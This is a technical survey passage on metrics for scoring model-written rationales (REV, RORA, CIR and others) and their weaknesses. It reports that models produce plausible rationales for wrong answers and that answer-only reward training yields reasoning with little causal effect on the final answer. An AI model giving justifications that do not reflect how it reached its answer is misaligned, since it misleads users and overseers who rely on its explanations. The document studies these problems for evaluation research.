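The label-first model's REV score, by contrast, did not fall until the variance passed about 20, even though its accuracy was already dropping. The model was making up plausible reasons for wrong answers, as with the "backache" rationale, and REV gives such reasons high scores. RQ behaved differently because it uses gold labels, so the wrong answers came to dominate its average. LAS changed less with noise in both settings. Chen and colleagues suggest that its simulator, which trains on the model's own outputs, had overfitted to the degraded ones.

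### GPT-3's explanations

Chen and colleagues reused the 250 GPT-3 explanations from Wiegreffe and colleagues because they came with human ratings. GPT-3 had been given the gold labels to explain. The evaluators were trained on ECQA.

In 80% of cases, a positive REV score agreed with the crowdworkers' majority verdict on whether a rationale supported its label. Only 35% of the rationales had a positive gain under LAS, and 23% under RQ. More than half scored exactly 0 under each. A score of 0 is ambiguous because the evaluator may have known the answer without the rationale.

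The 80% is less impressive given how often people said yes. In the original ratings, support averaged 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about three yes votes in four, so a rule that called every rationale supportive could get close to 80%. The crowdworkers agreed only moderately with each other on this question (0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so no automatic score could be expected to match them perfectly.

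Chen and colleagues also used histograms to compare REV with the ratings of how much information each explanation contained. REV's continuous scale makes finer distinctions than LAS and RQ, which have only three possible values per item. But two histograms can look alike even if the scores and ratings differ for most individual explanations.

### Chains of thought that support wrong answers

A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before giving its answer, so it resembles the rationale-first setting. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that prompting large models to do this greatly improved their results on maths problems. GPT-3's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, rose from 15.6% to 46.9%.

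On CommonsenseQA, chain-of-thought prompting raised LaMDA's accuracy slightly, from 53.6% to 57.9%, but lowered GPT-3's from 79.5% to 73.5%. To investigate why, Chen and colleagues used REV to score each chain of thought as a rationale for the answer that followed it.

| Model | Accuracy in the REV analysis | Mean REV |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 77% | 0.92 |
| LaMDA 137B | 59% | 0.99 |

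LaMDA was wrong far more often, but its rationales scored slightly higher. Within each model, the scores for correct and incorrect answers had similar distributions, and most were positive. The chains of thought generally supported whichever answer the model gave, so a high REV score was weak evidence that the answer was correct.

This is the most important limitation that Chen and colleagues admit. They suggest that later work could combine REV and accuracy in one score. The result also doesn't show whether the reasoning produced the answer, because a model that generated its answer first and then a justification for it could get the same scores.

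Chen and colleagues say their finding partly explains why chain of thought helped so little on these questions. It shows that the reasoning could support an answer without making it correct. It doesn't explain why reasoning helped so much more in maths, but later evidence suggests that the type of task matters. Sprague and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found large gains mainly in maths and logic. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, chain of thought made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

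## Later tests and uses of REV

In the paper that introduced RORA, at ACL 2024, Jiang and colleagues tested whether REV's scores match human judgments of individual rationales and how REV performs on true-or-false questions. The 2023 experiments had not shown either of these things. The paper criticizes REV, and one of its six authors is Hanjie Chen, who led REV's development.

### When the rationale states the label

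Jiang and colleagues used StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several steps of commonsense reasoning. One question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, and its human rationale lists three facts: Chuck Norris is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses.

The RORA paper tested its own metric and REV on human rationales and three artificial kinds. One only states the label ("The answer is True."), another adds that sentence to the human rationale, and the third is a vacuous rationale. A good metric should score the human rationale about the same with or without the stated label, and score both well above the texts that give no reason. RORA met this standard on StrategyQA and ECQA, but REV met it only on ECQA. The two metrics use different scales, so their values can't be compared directly.

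| Rationale | REV, StrategyQA | RORA, StrategyQA | REV, ECQA | RORA, ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | −0.038 | 0.115 | 0.284 | 1.30 |
| Human plus stated label | 0.145 | 0.119 | 0.271 | 1.33 |
| Vacuous | −0.005 | 0.043 | 0.013 | 0.325 |
| Stated label only | 0.147 | 0.038 | −0.010 | 0.025 |

REV subtracts only the information its evaluator can extract from the baseline. For the Chuck Norris question, the baseline is a statement that he could ride a horse. This implies the label "True" but doesn't contain the word, and the evaluator doesn't always infer the label with certainty. "The answer is True" removes the remaining uncertainty, which REV counts as new information. The vacuous rationale scores about zero because it nearly duplicates the baseline. REV therefore scores a restatement correctly if it resembles the baseline, but not if it reveals the label in another form.

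Real reasons can also add very little information to what the baseline already provides. When the rationales stated the label, the LAS evaluator predicted it correctly every time, which left LAS undefined. REV's evaluator could presumably do the same, so 0.147 should be close to the highest possible average REV score. If the logarithms are natural, the baseline alone typically gave the correct label a probability of about 0.86. The human rationales' score of −0.038 probably reflects a true value of zero and some estimation error, because conditional V-information can't be negative.

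Jiang and colleagues ran REV with T5-base evaluators, while Chen and colleagues had used T5 Large. A larger evaluator might infer "True" from the baseline more reliably. The stated label would then score lower, but so would the highest score real reasons could get, so a larger model would not solve the problem by itself.

### Agreement on individual rationales

Jiang and colleagues also had four language models write rationales for StrategyQA's questions and labels. Crowdworkers rated the rationales for 229 test questions on the same −1 to 3 scale as in the original human study.

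| Model | Human rating | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | −0.066 | 0.283 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.32 | −0.083 | 0.253 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.16 | −0.035 | 0.100 |
| Flan-T5 Large | 0.39 | −0.013 | 0.061 |

REV ranked the models in almost the reverse of the human order. Its four averages are so close that the order may be noise, but a useful score should have separated GPT-4 from Flan-T5 Large. The older scores did better here. RQ matched the human order, and LAS only swapped the top two models.

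REV's scores had a correlation of 0.05 with human ratings of individual rationales, compared with 0.36 for RORA. Even RORA's correlation is modest, accounting for only about 13% of the variation in the ratings. The test covers only one true-or-false dataset, so REV may agree better with human ratings on ECQA.

### Why ECQA looked better, and the restated question

On ECQA, "The answer is Rio de Janeiro" scored about zero, as it should. Jiang and colleagues explain this by arguing that the rationale alone doesn't determine the label, since ECQA has no fixed set of labels. Each question has its own options, which REV's evaluators don't see. The baseline's wording may also matter, because it already contains "Rio de Janeiro", whereas a StrategyQA baseline need not contain "True".

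Neither explanation is complete. Human rationales scored 0.284 on ECQA, so the baseline must have left some uncertainty in the evaluator's prediction of the label, which a sentence beginning "The answer is" should have removed. Perhaps the evaluator never learned to use such sentences, because human rationales rarely contain them.

Jiang and colleagues also found that a rationale can get a misleadingly high REV score without stating the label. Repeating the question scored 0.436. Their appendix doesn't name the dataset, but it is almost certainly ECQA, because they refer readers to that appendix when discussing ECQA, and 0.436 would be far above the apparent ceiling on StrategyQA. If so, repeating the question scored about 50% higher than the human explanations.

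REV's evaluators aren't given the question, so a rationale that repeats it can help them find the answer in the baseline. For example, if a rationale repeats "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?", an evaluator can compare the question with the baseline sentence and pick out "refrigerator". The result also makes it more likely that repeating the questions partly explains why T5 Large's rationales beat the human ones on CoS-E.

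### How RORA ignores leaked labels

RORA gives its evaluators the question and drops the vacuous baseline. Jiang and colleagues divide a rationale $R$ into the part that leaks the label, $R_L$, and the rest. They then try to estimate what the rest adds for a reader who has the question $X$:

$$S(R) = I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \setminus R_L \to Y \mid X).$$

Deleting the leaking words is not enough, because the gaps give clues. In "she did ___ win", the missing word is almost certainly "not". Jiang and colleagues found in pilot experiments that models learn to exploit such clues, so RORA replaces the words instead:

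1. A small, lightly trained model learns to predict the label from the rationale alone. It is too weak to do much reasoning, so it relies mostly on giveaways. RORA estimates how much each word contributes to the predictions, averages this over the dataset, and flags the words above a threshold.
2. A T5-base model fills in the flagged words again, once for each possible label. This produces one version of the dataset where the sentence reads "The answer is True" throughout, and another where it reads "The answer is False". Words that don't depend on the label mostly come back unchanged, so flagging a useful word by accident does little harm.
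3. An evaluator trains on all the versions together. The correct labels stay as they were, so "The answer is True" no longer predicts them.
4. A second evaluator trains on the question alone. The RORA score is the average log probability of the label from the first evaluator, minus the average from the second, on the original rationales.

The training in step 3 uses a method called invariant risk minimisation, which looks for predictions that hold up across every version $e$ of the data:

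$$\mathcal{L}(\Phi) = \sum_{e}\left(\mathcal{L}^e(\Phi) + \lambda\left\|\nabla_{w|w=1}\,\mathcal{L}^e(w\cdot\Phi)\right\|^2\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^e$ is the evaluator's ordinary prediction loss on version $e$, and $w$ scales its outputs up or down. The second term is zero if making the predictions slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss on any version. An evaluator that relies on the word "True" will often be confidently wrong, so less confidence would reduce its loss, and the second term penalizes it. The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

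The detection, rewriting and penalty lowered the score of "The answer is True" on StrategyQA from 0.673 to 0.038. The first score is close to 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, which is the gain in going from a coin toss to certainty.

### What RORA does not fix

Some leakage still affects RORA's scores. On ECQA, vacuous rationales scored 0.325, not far below the 0.398 for CoS-E's human rationales. The small gap could be partly justified, since some of CoS-E's rationales are nearly as uninformative, but a pure restatement should score close to zero.

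RORA scores also depend on the language models used as evaluators. When Jiang and colleagues replaced T5-base with DeBERTaV3-large, the average score for StrategyQA's human rationales rose from 0.115 to 0.381, but the ranking of the four models' rationales stayed the same.

Users must also choose the threshold and $\lambda$. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 20 made the scores with and without the stated label converge. Values above 100 pushed the scores towards zero, because the evaluator started to ignore useful information too. The four models' rankings stayed the same over a fairly wide range of settings.

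Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that RORA does not directly address whether a rationale is factual or consistent, and that easy-to-follow reasoning seems to raise the score. This may be why GPT-4's rationales scored more than twice as high as StrategyQA's human-written ones, which list the relevant facts without explaining the reasoning steps. The crowdworkers didn't rate the human-written rationales, so it is unknown whether they would also have rated GPT-4's higher.

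RORA explicitly builds on REV, and Jiang and colleagues call the final evaluator the "REV model" in their released code. RORA takes more work to run than REV because it has to train a leak detector and a rewriter before it can train that evaluator.

### REV without the restated answer

In *Socratic Reasoning Improves Positive Text Rewriting*, Goel, Daheim and Gurevych (2024) used REV for a different task. They trained models to rewrite negative thoughts as more positive ones, a technique from cognitive behavioural therapy. GPT-4 wrote the rationales, each a series of questions and answers leading from the negative thought to the positive one.

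In their version of REV, the rewritten thought replaces the label. The baseline is the negative thought, plus a description of the person or situation if the dataset has one. They skipped the fine-tuning and took the probabilities from GPT-Neo 2.7B, an existing language model, citing earlier work that found this equally effective.

The average score was positive on all three of their datasets, which Goel and colleagues interpret as evidence that the rationales add useful information. But their baseline doesn't contain the rewritten thought, so a positive score could come from a rationale's reasoning or from its repeating that thought. GPT-4 had the rewritten thought in its input when it wrote the rationales. In one example, the rewritten thought begins "I am not a failure", and the rationale ends with the person saying "I'm not a complete failure".

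A separate comparison gives better evidence that the rationales help. Two graduate students compared rewritings from the same model trained with and without the rationales. They preferred the version trained with rationales more than 65% of the time, and most of the other comparisons were ties.

In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) cite REV as a measure of how much new information a rationale contains, but they measure informativeness in other ways, including ratings from language models. They found that correctness, plausibility and completeness best predicted which response people preferred. Informativeness was a weaker predictor and sometimes counted against a response. This suggests that even if REV worked perfectly, it would capture only a small part of what people like in an explanation.

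### Newer scores that resemble REV

Other researchers have measured how reasoning changes the probability of an answer without presenting their scores as versions of REV. Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025), in *Chart-RVR*, trained small models to answer questions about charts and explain their reasoning. To score an explanation $a$ for a chart $x$ and correct answer $y^*$, they used

$$\Delta \log P = \log P_W(y^* \mid x, a) - \log P_W(y^* \mid x),$$

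where $W$ is Qwen2.5VL-72B, a much larger model that they did not train further. An explanation can raise this score by stating the answer, since the formula subtracts no restatement. They left out two datasets that consist largely of questions with only two possible answers, the kind that caused trouble for REV.

The formula has the same form as REV's, and the results also depend on the reader's prior knowledge. The average gain for the new model was +3.66 on PlotQA but −4.3 on ChartQA, even though Sinha and colleagues scored only explanations that came with correct answers. They suspect that the base model had memorised some of ChartQA. The large model used as the judge had also written the explanations in the training data, so it may favour models that learned to imitate its style. To guard against this, Sinha and colleagues also tried a different large model as the judge and ran a human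 study.

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, directly studied the prior beliefs of the model reading the rationale. One of their measures, informativeness, is how much a rationale improves a model's prediction, and it needs no separately trained evaluator. They also gave models reasoning that another model had written for an answer they didn't favour. Models with strong prior beliefs switched to the new answer 38% to 51% of the time, compared with 57% to 83% for those with weak ones. A low score can therefore result from the model's strong prior beliefs rather than a poor rationale. Wan and colleagues argue that such beliefs also help explain why chain of thought does so little for commonsense questions.

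In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 18 tasks with and without rationales, and the rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of them. They used V-information only to check whether longer rationales go with harder datasets, not to score the rationales. They report a correlation of 0.895, but its direction is puzzling because more V-information normally means that a dataset is easier.

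A smaller test in the same paper is closer to REV. Zhu and colleagues cut a rationale off at successive points and had the model generate 100 answers each time. They expected the final answer to become steadily more common, but its frequency mostly fluctuated and then jumped once. REV compares only the probabilities with and without the whole rationale, so it can't distinguish a gradual argument from one decisive phrase.

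### Whether the reasoning affects the answer

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used a similar cutting method in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* to test one part of faithfulness. To compute their first score, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), they stop a model after each token (a word or part of a word) of its reasoning and make it answer immediately. They then average how far the probability of the final answer at each stop is from its probability after the full reasoning. A score of zero means the model's answer was effectively fixed before it wrote any reasoning.

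Their other score, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), deletes exact copies of the answer from the reasoning. A separate model then predicts the answer from what remains, once with the question and once without it. The score is 1 if the two predictions match and 0 otherwise. Deleting exact copies is a simpler defence against leakage than RORA's, and it would miss a paraphrase of the answer.

| Score | Subtracts a vacuous baseline | Trains evaluators | Tests faithfulness |
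|---|---|---|---|
| REV (Chen and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No |
| RORA (Jiang and colleagues) | No | Yes | No |
| Adapted REV (Goel and colleagues) | No | No | No |
| Log-probability gain (Sinha and colleagues) | No | No | No |
| CIR (Yu and colleagues) | No | No | Yes, in part |
| SR (Yu and colleagues) | No | No | No |

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 40 reasoning tasks, rewarding it only for its final answers. Accuracy generally improved, but CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17. On tasks where both scores ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. Adding CIR and SR to the reward raised both scores without reducing accuracy. A rationale with a CIR of zero could still get a high REV score.
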